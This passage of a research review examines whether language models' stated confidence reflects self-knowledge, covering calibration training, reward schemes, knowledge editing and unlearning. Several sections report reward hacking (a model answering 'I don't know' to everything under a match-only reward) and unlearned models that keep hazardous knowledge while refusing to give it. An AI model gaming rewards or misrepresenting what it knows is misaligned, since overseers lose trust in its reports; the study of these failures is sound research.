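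The gap also appeared in four reasoning models, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of 0.16. Log-probabilities are a less reliable standard for these models, because the uncertainty is spread through the reasoning and may have disappeared by the time the model writes its answer. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than log-probabilities did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them, so users of reasoning models may have no better signal to rely on than stated confidence.

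If a model withdraws every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings will predict its decisions perfectly, however inaccurate they are, so a gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Kumaran recognizes this and uses the remainders to decide between two accounts. In the first, stated confidence *V* is a noisy reading of the evidence *E* that the answer is right, while in the second it also contains a separate tendency to commit. He expects *V*'s remainder to predict nothing under the first account, because it would be only noise.

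That prediction doesn't follow from the account as he describes it, in which the model abstains whenever *V* is below a threshold θ:

$$V=E+u,\qquad \text{abstain if }V<\theta$$

Subtracting *E* leaves *u*. If *u* is an error unrelated to the truth, it won't predict correctness, but it will predict abstention, because the model acts on *V* with the error included. A tendency to stand by an answer would produce the same pattern, so the remainders don't show whether the model has that tendency or mistakenly judges the answer to be right. Since the confidence report and the decision came from separate prompts, *u* must at least be a stable property of how the model responds to that answer, rather than random variation in the wording of one reply.

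### Activity that precedes the decision

Kumaran looked for this property in Gemma 4 31B, at the position just after the answer, where the earlier Gemma experiments had found a stored evaluation. The model had not yet seen the prompt about abstaining, but a probe at this position predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the decision probe reached 0.68 and the correctness probe 0.53. Much of what determines the decision therefore appears only after the model has seen the options and its answer, which suggests that the decision depends on more than how hard the question looks.

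He also repeated the steering with a new design. Using hidden states from before any mention of abstention, he built one direction from answers with high and low stated confidence, and another from answers with high and low log-probabilities. He then removed from the first direction whatever it shared with the second. Steering Gemma towards low confidence along the remaining direction increased abstention, while steering towards high confidence reduced it slightly, perhaps because abstention was already low. Because this direction, unlike the one in the March study, could not have come from a preference for an abstention option, the result is better evidence that whatever stated confidence adds to log-probabilities can affect a model's choices.

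These results help to explain the earlier finding that Gemma 3's ratings contained much information that its log-probabilities did not. Much of that information may concern whether the model will keep its answer, which would explain why the ratings are still worse than the log-probabilities at predicting whether the answer is correct.

On this reading, stated confidence can still be a self-assessment. People who are wrong about a fact also report high confidence and act on it, and Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence. But a report of 95% is better evidence that the model will stick to its answer than that the answer is right. A developer who checks only whether a model's stated confidence agrees with its later choices could therefore find close agreement in a model that is confident in its wrong answers and sticks to them.

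## What training on past successes and failures teaches

A developer can train a model on which of its own answers were right, information that no human writer could have recorded. The model might learn to read its own state when it receives a question, or it might instead learn which kinds of question it usually gets wrong, like the lookup table in the example of models A and B. Either would make its confidence more accurate on questions similar to those in the training set, so researchers also test it on unfamiliar kinds of question.

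### GPT-3's marks in arithmetic

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They chose arithmetic partly because GPT-3's abilities there differ greatly from people's, so copying human expressions of doubt would not help. They sorted the problems into types by operation, number of digits and number format, and had GPT-3 answer 100 problems of each type. They used the share it got right as the confidence label for every problem of that type.

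The roughly 10,000 training examples all involved addition or subtraction. The researchers then tested GPT-3 on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training problems and 65% on the questions with several right answers, so it had to become more confident on those questions to stay calibrated. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) from the main comparison.

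| Source of confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---:|---:|
| Percentage stated after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, with training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Probability of the answer, without training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| The same confidence every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence did much better than the alternatives on questions with several correct answers. On multiplication and division, it was no better than giving the same confidence every time, and worse than using the probabilities GPT-3 already assigned to its answers.

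The labels could teach GPT-3 only about types of problem. Lin and colleagues note that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low-confidence label because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications. Learning such labels perfectly would give a model its accuracy on each type of problem but no information about individual problems. To check whether simple rules could explain the results, the researchers fitted a formula based on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The scores for stated confidence in this comparison differ from those in the main one. On questions with several answers, GPT-3 scored 0.290 and the formula 0.297, where lower is better. GPT-3 had a clearer lead on multiplication and division, 0.127 to 0.177, but the formula's training data included neither operation, so it couldn't have captured how hard they are for GPT-3.

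The training did teach GPT-3 something it could not have learned by imitating human text. In a version with five levels of confidence, the researchers replaced "lowest", "low" and so on with the names John, Sam, Matt, Dan and Tom, and the results improved very slightly. No human text uses "Dan" to express a degree of confidence, so GPT-3 must have learned from the labels when to write it. GPT-3 also did almost as well with 50 labelled examples in the prompt and no change to its weights. Lin and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already represented its uncertainty and only had to learn to express it. The results are equally consistent with GPT-3 representing how hard arithmetic problems are, rather than its own uncertainty.

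### Judging answers or remembering topics

Marking each answer right or wrong provides more information than an average score for each type of question. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 20,000 marked answers from 16 datasets. Each trained model read a question and a proposed answer and predicted whether the answer was right. Training on about 1,000 marked answers was enough to beat methods that only prompt the model, and gains diminished after about 5,000.

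Training a model on its past successes and failures could work in two ways. If you spoke only English but kept a record of how often a friend makes mistakes in each of several foreign languages, you could predict her errors by recognizing which language she is speaking and looking up her record, without understanding a word. You could also learn the languages and notice the mistakes yourself.

To separate these possibilities, the researchers kept the marks for the model's real answers but replaced the answers themselves with incorrect options. A wrong answer could then be marked "right", so the only pattern left to learn was which questions the model tended to get right. Training on this altered set worked about as well as a probe on the unaltered model's hidden states, but training on the real answers worked significantly better. The models had therefore learned both something about which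 questions lead to errors and something about how to judge an answer.

Neither ability has to be self-knowledge, since another model can learn from the same record and judge the same answer. Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at predicting which of LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right. Text embeddings from separate models also did about as well as probes on the answering model's own internal states. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that these uncertainty estimates are probably not specific to the model. Xiao and colleagues' later findings agree, using a predictor trained on eight models' records of right and wrong answers.

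Calibration also depended on a training penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions. The penalty cut the ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 but raised the AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716. Without it, the models could rank answers almost as well, but the probabilities they assigned were much less accurate.

### What preference training does to calibration

Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models after preference training. The models' answer probabilities looked poorly calibrated, as Tian and colleagues also found. Kadavath's group expected this, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward.

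A simple adjustment largely repaired the damage. If a model gives option *i* the probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, a temperature *T* changes it to:

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even but keeps the options in the same order. With two options and *T* = 2.5, for example, a probability of 97% becomes 80%. A temperature of 2.5 worked on three sets of questions, so in these models preference training seems mainly to have exaggerated the probabilities, without destroying the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might do damage that no temperature can undo. The adjustment changes only the answer probabilities, not what a chatbot says when a user asks how sure it is.

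The problem extends beyond training on human preferences. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, say that standard reinforcement learning often worsens calibration, citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. They focus on reasoning models, which developers typically train with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

### Why right-or-wrong marks reward guessing

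That reward scores a lucky guess the same as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" the same as a mistake. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it declines the other 40, but if it guesses, it averages 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones. Training on this score favours guessing, as does a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, credit Kalai and colleagues (2025) with the argument that rewarding a model for always answering encourages it to invent answers.

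A penalty for mistakes changes the calculation. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −*k* and declining scores 0, then answering with a chance *p* of being right has the expected score:

$$p-k(1-p),\qquad\text{which is positive when } p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

With *k* = 1, the 40 guesses lose 32 points on average, and the model scores higher if it declines every question it has less than a 50% chance of getting right. With *k* = 0, the threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making. Goldberg's scheme, described in the first section, sets *k* at 3.

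Training with a penalty still only requires the model to decide whether to answer each question. With *k* = 1, it should answer whether its chance of being right is 55% or 95%, so the training gives it no incentive to distinguish the two.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues therefore have the model write a confidence *q* after its answer and include it in the reward. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

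$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. Suppose that the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60%, it earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 100%, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of only 0.20. Stating 50% gives 0.35. For any chance *p* of being right, the average works out as:

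$$\mathbb E[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The best stated confidence *q* is therefore always *p*, the probability that the answer is right, and the expected score is then *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

That last property depends on including the reward for correctness. If the reward were only the Brier term, a model could give a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct would lose 0.24 on average. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, allow this. A logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier term would allow it even with the reward for correctness. With natural logarithms, the honest 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, less than the zero for an absurd one.

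The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and compared it with the same model trained on right-or-wrong marks. They had removed some of the supporting paragraphs, so that a third of the questions had all the evidence, a third had part of it and a third had none. The other results are averages over six datasets that neither version trained on.

| Method | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other data | ECE, other data |
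|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated confidence, right-or-wrong reward | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Answer's token probability, right-or-wrong reward | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Separate classifier, right-or-wrong reward | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated confidence, calibration reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

With the calibration reward, the model answered 62.1% of the questions in HotpotQA, the training dataset, correctly, only slightly below the 63.0% it reached with the right-or-wrong reward. Under the right-or-wrong reward, the scores for its stated confidence on HotpotQA match those of a model that always claims 100% confidence. That training still reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) there from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model became more accurate while its stated confidence stayed just as high.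 On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, the ECE rose. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore harmed calibration here only outside the training data.

A low ECE on HotpotQA is easy to achieve, since stating 62% confidence for every answer would score about zero. That constant forecast would have a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model, so the model's confidence was only modestly informative. Part of that information was in the prompt, where any reader could notice that the supporting paragraphs were missing. The probability of the answer's tokens also ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better than the new stated confidence did. The reward's clear effect was to make the model's stated confidence informative.

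On the other datasets, stated confidence had a clear lead over both the token probabilities and the classifier. Little of this lead seems to come from the analysis of its uncertainty that the model wrote before giving a number, since the ECE on these datasets rose only from 0.21 to 0.26 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis. They also suggest that the model benefits from using the same internal representations to answer and to judge the answer. The classifier started from the same pretrained model, though, so this comparison doesn't test the model against an unrelated one. The training also didn't remove overconfidence. When the researchers sampled several contradictory answers to a question from an unfamiliar dataset, the model's confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

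### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

Yax and colleagues examined more directly what a model learns from its past scores. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, the medical dataset MedMCQA and a set of arithmetic problems that the researchers generated. The models answered without written reasoning, and the researchers defined accuracy on a question as the probability a model gave to the correct option.

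They also calculated how concentrated each model's probabilities were, whichever option was correct. For a question with *M* options, they calculated output consistency from the entropy *H* of those probabilities, a measure that Ackerman also used:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

It is 0 if all the options have equal probability and 1 if a single option has all of it.

The researchers added a probe at the end of each network and trained it together with a small set of extra weights, much as Kadavath and colleagues had trained P(IK). They tested the models on whole topics left out of training, such as ophthalmology, physiology and skin for models trained on MedMCQA. Before training, the percentages the models stated had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on held-out topics. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. The improvement is probably real,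 but it is hard to measure because the untrained models had to write a percentage while the trained ones used a probe, and because the prompts omitted the chat formatting used to train some of these models.

On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B followed its consistency more closely than its accuracy, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.81. Its confidence was high on questions it reliably answered correctly and also on many it reliably got wrong, so a plot of confidence against accuracy was U-shaped. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score expected from guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was far lower. On arithmetic, its confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.84.

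The next table gives the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, averaged over the ten models. A positive number means confidence followed accuracy more closely than it followed consistency. The last column shows the results after the researchers retrained the models with the probe halfway through the network.

| Trained on | Tested on | Probe at the end | Probe in the middle |
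|---|---|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic | A new type of arithmetic problem | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | New topics in the same dataset | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All the datasets | −0.13 | −0.13 |

After training on arithmetic, models' confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Yax and colleagues attribute this to distance from the training data. The held-out arithmetic problems were multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training set included both harder multiplications and equally easy additions. Philosophy, a held-out topic in MMLU-Pro, is not as similar to any of the training topics. The researchers used text embeddings to measure how far each test question was from the 100 most similar training questions. The greater the distance, the more closely confidence matched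 consistency instead of accuracy (correlation 0.49). This correlation pools arithmetic with factual questions, so other differences between the two may account for part of it.

The order of learning supports their account. On every dataset, confidence began to track consistency early in training. On science and medicine, it later tracked accuracy almost perfectly, but only on the training questions, and it still tracked consistency on new topics. The models had learned how well they did on those particular questions. On arithmetic, confidence quickly came to track accuracy, and this extended to the held-out problems.

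Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, based on how concentrated the model's own beliefs are, and accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, which an outside observer could also gain by watching the model's results. But a record of results by topic can't fully explain the arithmetic result. All the held-out problems were of one type, so such a record would give them all the same confidence, and a correlation of 0.99 requires confidence that differs between problems. The trained network may have used finer patterns, such as the length of the numbers, or it may have learned to identify the correct option better than the original model could.

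The first-person interpretation also needs another test. A probe at the end of the network could have picked up consistency from the answer probabilities the model was about to produce. Yax and colleagues ruled out this simple explanation by moving the probe to the middle of the network, where confidence still followed consistency. But answers are probably more scattered on questions that look hard, and a probe could predict that scatter from the question. The researchers did not check whether a second model, trained on the first model's marks, would follow the first model's consistency equally well. Until someone does, consistency tracking could reflect either the model's own state or question difficulty.

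### Errors that a model makes every time

Consistency does not depend on which option is correct. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.97 as the capital of France and three other cities 0.01 each. It also gives Sydney 0.97 as the capital of Australia, and Canberra and two other cities 0.01 each. Its accuracy is 0.97 on the first question and 0.01 on the second, but its consistency is 0.88 on both. If its confidence depends only on consistency, it must be equally confident in both answers, however well its developers calibrate it. Asking again rarely reveals the error, because the model will nearly always say Sydney.

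Training can't correct this without further information. Suppose that the model's favourite option is right on 70% of the questions where its probabilities look like this. Its average accuracy on them is then:

$$0.7\times0.97+0.3\times0.01\approx0.68$$

If the model can't tell these questions apart, predicting 0.68 for all of them gives the lowest squared error. That is far too low for Paris and far too high for Sydney, but it is calibrated on average. So even when the training target is accuracy, a model without better information does best by basing its confidence on consistency.

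People seem to have a similar limit. Yax and colleagues cite a study by Caziot and Mamassian (2021) in which people's confidence in what they had seen reflected their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. This fits Koriat's results on deceptive questions. The limit may not be absolute in models, since Cheang and colleagues' best probe partly separated recalled errors from correct answers.

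To flag the Sydney error reliably, a model needs evidence from outside its current beliefs, such as a reference work, a better-informed model or a mark on a similar question. In Yax and colleagues' experiments, marks helped in this way only on questions similar to the marked ones. A developer who wants warnings about confident mistakes in tax law would therefore need marked answers on tax law, and perhaps on the particular rules users ask about. Marked answers on medicine would mostly teach the model to report how settled its answer is.

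## Whether confidence follows added or removed knowledge

Teaching a model the answer to a question does not change the question's topic, its wording or the fame of the people in it. Confidence based on those features should therefore stay the same, while confidence based on the model's own knowledge should rise, and fall again if the model loses the fact. This makes adding or removing a fact a more direct test of what confidence is based on than comparing different questions.

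It is hard to add or remove a fact without changing something else in the model. Training a model on a fact also makes the names in it more familiar, and training it to forget a fact may teach it to refuse questions on the subject. A change in confidence is evidence of self-monitoring only if such side effects can't explain it.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

The simplest way to add knowledge is to put it in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues did this with a 52-billion-parameter model they had trained to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model predicted a P(IK) of 18%. Placing a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78%, although they had not trained the model to take such articles into account. Articles also raised the average P(IK)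 across trivia questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

The researchers also added hints to GSM8K maths problems. Each hint was part or all of a worked solution, and P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more of it. For misleading hints, they used the model's worked solutions that ended in a wrong answer. These produced lower P(IK) than correct hints, but still partly fooled the models. Hints copied from a different problem lowered P(IK).

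The experiment shows that P(IK) takes account of what the model has just read, so it isn't a fixed judgement of how hard the question looks. Longer prompts don't always raise it, since irrelevant hints lowered it. But this sensitivity to the prompt may have nothing to do with what the model has stored in its weights, because any other model could read the same prompt and see that an article about a rodeo hall of fame will probably answer a question about one. Kadavath and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that models may use stored knowledge and knowledge from the prompt in related ways.

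Giving the model an article on the right subject with the answer removed would make the test stricter. If P(IK) rose just as much, the model would be responding to the match between the article and the question. Passing this test would show only that the model reads carefully, so researchers also need to add facts to the weights, where another model can't read them.

### Training a model to say what it knows

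Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They first needed a model that could report its knowledge reasonably well, so they developed a training method called ESMA (Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment). ESMA uses two separate prompts for each trivia question. One asks for the answer, and the other asks whether the model knows the answer and tells it to say "Yes" only if it is sure. The model can't see its answer when it judges whether it knows it, so this judgement resembles P(IK) more than P(True).

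The model earns one point for a right answer (*C*) and another if its "Yes" or "No" matches whether the answer was right (*A*):

$$R=C+A$$

If the model has a chance *p* of answering correctly, saying "Yes" gives an average reward of 2*p* and saying "No" gives *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1, so it should say "Yes" when *p* is above 50%. As in Damani and colleagues' reward, the point for a right answer discourages deliberate mistakes. When Park and colleagues rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer every question with "I don't know" and then correctly report that it didn't know.

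Standard training works out from a single prompt how each weight should change, which makes it awkward to reward agreement between two prompts. An evolution strategy avoids this calculation. In each of 750 rounds, the researchers made 32 copies of the model, added a little random noise ε to the weights of each, and scored the copies on 256 questions. They then moved the model's weights θ towards the noise that had helped:

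$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat F_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here *N* is the number of copies, α sets the step size, and *F̂<sub>i</sub>* is the score of copy *i* relative to the average.

Their main measure is type-2 d′, which psychologists use for people's judgements of their own answers. It compares two rates. The hit rate *H* is how often the model says "Yes" to questions it answers correctly, and the false-alarm rate *F* is how often it says "Yes" to questions it gets wrong. The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts each rate into a position on a bell curve:

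$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

A model that says "Yes" equally often in both cases has a d′ of 0, and Park and colleagues describe a d′ of 1 as moderate. The published figures for Qwen2.5 1.5B imply that its hit rate stayed at 58% while its false-alarm rate fell from 50% to 23%, which raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.93. The next table also gives AUROCs, which use the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" instead of the reply itself.

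| Model | d′, before and after | AUROC, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20, 0.93 | 0.67, 0.75 | 43%, 42% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29, 1.02 | 0.60, 0.75 | 36%, 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64, 0.94 | 0.68, 0.75 | 50%, 61% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.71, 0.77 | 69%, 76% |

The AUROCs show a smaller improvement than d′ does. If the model's underlying confidence followed two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, the two measures would be related as follows:

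$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

A d′ of 0.20 would then correspond to an AUROC of 0.56, but the smallest model already had an AUROC of 0.67 before training. Its probabilities contained information that was missing from its replies. ESMA worked partly by bringing that information into the replies, as Damani and colleagues' reward did for stated percentages.

The 3B model's large gain in accuracy is unlikely to come from new knowledge. Before training, it scored below the 1.5B model, so the training probably corrected something about how it worded its answers.

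Other training methods improved d′ less. In the 1.5B model, training on examples of correct "Yes" and "No" replies raised it to 0.40, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.31 with PPO and 0.70 with GRPO. Kapoor and colleagues' calibration training cut the ECE from 0.804 to 0.078 but raised d′ only to 0.43, another case of good calibration with modest discrimination.

ESMA's improvement carried over to three other sets of factual questions without more training. For the 1.5B model, d′ on these sets was between 0.66 and 1.12, so the model probably had not just learned quirks of TriviaQA. It could still have learned which facts are obscure, because obscure facts are hard in every set. To rule this out, the researchers used facts that nobody could have known.

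They also tried to find where in the network the improvement came from. Applying only the largest 10% of the weight changes raised d′ to 0.75, about three-quarters of the full gain. They suggest that a specialized part of the network may be responsible. This is weak evidence, because the largest changes would matter most even without a specialized part. If the changes followed a bell curve, the largest tenth would account for 44% of their total squared size, and the smallest 60% for 13%. The influential changes were also spread fairly evenly across the layers.

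### Facts about events that never happened

The invented facts came from *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025). They had GPT-4o make up 100 events and write 15 documents about each, in styles such as news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries, with five questions per document. They also had GPT-4o try each question without the document, to find which ones a model could answer by guessing.

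Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of the question-answer pairs, then applied ESMA using only TriviaQA, which contains nothing about the invented events. Finally, they asked the model which questions about those events it could answer. The table gives their results and the agreement that a model of the same accuracy would reach by always saying "No".

| Stage | Accuracy | d′ | Agreement of "Yes" or "No" with correctness | Agreement if always "No" |
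|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before learning the facts | 1.45% | 0.23 | 76.18% | 98.55% |
| After learning half of them | 51.64% | 0.20 | 53.92% | 48.36% |
| After ESMA | 51.09% | 0.65 | 48.97% | 48.91% |

Learning the facts did not by itself make the model better at reporting which ones it knew. Its accuracy rose from about 1% to 52%, but d′ stayed near 0.2. Because d′ later rose to 0.65, Park and colleagues conclude that ESMA connects a model's reports to newly acquired knowledge.

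The published figures don't support this conclusion well. After ESMA, the model's replies agreed with its correctness in 48.97% of cases, almost exactly the score it would have got by answering "No" every time. That score is compatible with a d′ of 0.65 only if the model answered "Yes" to about 0.13% of the questions it got right and 0.01% of those it got wrong. The dataset had at most 7,500 questions, so the result would depend on about five "Yes" replies, and one more mistaken "Yes" would lower d′ noticeably.

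Unless one of these figures is a misprint, the model had learned half of the answers but denied knowing nearly all of them. Its probabilities may still have been higher for the taught facts than for the others, but too low in both groups for it to answer "Yes". An AUROC for the invented events, like the ones for TriviaQA, would show whether they were.

Even if the probabilities separated the two groups, the result would be hard to interpret, because the researchers don't explain how they chose which half of the questions to teach. If they chose at random, every event would almost certainly have contributed to both halves, because each has up to 75 questions. Familiar names then wouldn't distinguish taught questions from untaught ones. If they took the first half of a file sorted by event, the model would have seen the names in one half and not the other, and recognizing names would be enough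 to separate the halves. Kirchenbauer and colleagues do supply a split that keeps whole events apart, but it covers documents and puts two-thirds of the events in the training set, so it doesn't match the half that the model learned.

Even a random split would leave a second cue, because the model trained on the exact wording of the taught questions for ten rounds. It could recognize a question without checking whether it could recall the answer. Reder and Metcalfe studied this kind of cue familiarity in people. The invented events rule out familiarity from pretraining, as Park and colleagues intended, but the lessons themselves made the taught questions familiar.

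Researchers could remove this cue by teaching the facts through the documents and using the questions only for the test. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that models trained on the documents got better at answering questions about them. The models improved least when trained on plain structured lists of the same facts, so varied documents seem to teach more than bare statements do. They caution that some of their results could reflect familiarity with the fictional material in general rather than with the individual facts.

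Training on documents would also avoid the problem Goldberg described, in which training on question-answer pairs makes a model more willing to answer every question, whether or not it was taught the answer.

The order of training matters too. When Park and colleagues used PPO or GRPO instead of ESMA for confidence training after the model had learned the invented facts, the training erased that knowledge. Accuracy on the facts fell to nearly zero before the model's reports of what it knew had improved.

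### Replacing a fact

Knowledge editing changes a chosen fact in a model's weights without retraining the whole model. For example, an edit might make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The tower's name is just as familiar afterwards, so familiarity with the name can't explain a change in the model's confidence.

Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, found that edited models become less confident in their predictions. They argue that because editing directly alters token probabilities the model acquired in pretraining, those probabilities may no longer match how often the model is right. An edited model could then give the new answer reliably while assigning it too low a probability.

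Low confidence might also be an accurate sign that the edit is incomplete. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues) reports that edited models still tend to produce the original fact, even after edits that score almost perfectly on the usual tests. Suppose the model gives the new answer, "Rome", a probability of 0.6 and the original, "Paris", 0.3. It answers "Rome" when asked directly, but a different context could bring "Paris" back. The 0.6 is too low as a forecast of the model's answer to this prompt, but it may be a reasonable measure of how firmly the model holds the new fact.

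Editing a model's knowledge is a limited test of self-monitoring because it replaces one stored answer with another. The model can recall an answer both before and after the edit, so the output of a monitor that detects whether an answer is available should change little. Testing such a monitor requires adding a fact the model lacked or removing one it had.

Edits can also disturb confidence about facts that nobody edited. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, chose 174 facts that Qwen2.5-7B knew well and showed the model passages that agreed or disagreed with its memory. For a question *q* and a passage *c*, he measured how strongly the model preferred the alternative answer to the one it remembered:

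$$M(q,c)=\log P(y_{\text{alt}}\mid q,c)-\log P(y_{\text{mem}}\mid q,c)$$

A value far from zero in either direction means the model was confident in its choice. Anand then made 1,000 edits about other subjects and repeated the measurement. The error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2% among the quarter of choices in which the model was most confident, but rose far less across all choices.

The gentler of two settings of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did not change the model's MMLU score of 62.75%. Anand ranked the model's choices by confidence and averaged the error rate over every possible cut-off. This average rose by 0.107 after the LoRA edits, compared with 0.005 after random changes of a similar size. But the edits also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, and random damage that harmed its predictions almost as much raised the average by 0.088. MEMIT, which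 calculates changes to particular weights, gives better evidence of an effect specific to editing, because it raised the average by 0.102 with little harm to the prediction of ordinary text.

This study measured whether the model chose its memory or a document, rather than the confidence it stated. Its practical lesson still applies to any test that changes a model's weights. Such a test also needs to measure confidence on untouched facts, because the procedure that adds a fact may disturb the model's confidence in general, or even wreck the model. In three of Anand's five combinations of model and editing method, accuracy on MMLU fell to the level of guessing, yet the edits appeared to have succeeded every time.

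### Facts that a model has been trained to forget

Developers use unlearning to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous information from a trained model. This allows the reverse test, since a model that monitors its knowledge should lose confidence in what it has forgotten. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined nine unlearning methods, using questions that included those in WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. The methods fall into three families, and each family fails in a different way.

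One family of unlearning methods scrambles the model's internal representations of the unwanted material. After one of these methods, RMU, removed knowledge of the withdrawn painkiller Vioxx, the model invented a description of the drug. A second family, gradient ascent, trains the model away from the correct answers, and one such method made the model repeat meaningless tokens. Models trained with either kind of method rarely declined to answer, even when the prompt included a strong reminder that they could.

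The invented description resembles Claude's answer about Andrej Karpathy. If unlearning removes what a model has stored about Vioxx but leaves the name familiar, the name may still suppress a refusal. Researchers could test this by checking whether known-entity features stay active after unlearning. They would also need to know whether the model already invented answers about drugs it had never read about. If it did, we would expect it to invent one about Vioxx too, and its failure to refuse would be little evidence of what unlearning does.

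Methods in the third family train the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the unwanted material. After training with the method that Gu and colleagues tested from this family, the model often refused open questions but still did well on the multiple-choice questions, where a model that had lost the knowledge would score about 25%. The trained model had kept much of the information and learned not to give it.

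To check whether refusals were stable, the researchers asked the model each refused question again. They multiplied the share of questions it refused at first by the share of those refusals it repeated. If a model refuses 80 of 100 questions and repeats 40 of those refusals, it scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A model can refuse a question consistently and still have the fact stored, so this measure is useful only alongside a test of what the model has retained.

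Choosing "I don't know" from a list can be equally misleading. Several models trained by gradient ascent often chose that option, despite serious damage to their general knowledge. Gu and colleagues replaced the option's text with "I like the weather in California" and left it in the same place. A model that was expressing doubt should have stopped choosing it, but these models chose it at similarly high rates. When the researchers shuffled the options, the rates fell towards chance, because the models had been choosing a position in the list.

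The paper's own method, ReVa, starts with a model that RMU has already altered and trains its internal activity towards a direction associated with refusal. On forgotten material, ReVa's score for repeated refusals was nearly double that of the next best method. This could be useful to a developer who wants a model to stop inventing facts about drugs, but it isn't evidence that the model recognised a gap in its knowledge, because the training taught it to refuse on those subjects.

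A model can also infer a fact from related facts after the fact itself has been removed. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano. It can still infer this if it retains the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. They tested what a model still accepted about related people, places and things, and had a strong language model judge whether the supposedly forgotten fact followed. They concluded that the usual tests overstate how much models forget.

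These cases call for different confidence, even when the model's reply is the same:

| What happened to the fact | Open question | Multiple choice and related questions | What low confidence would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
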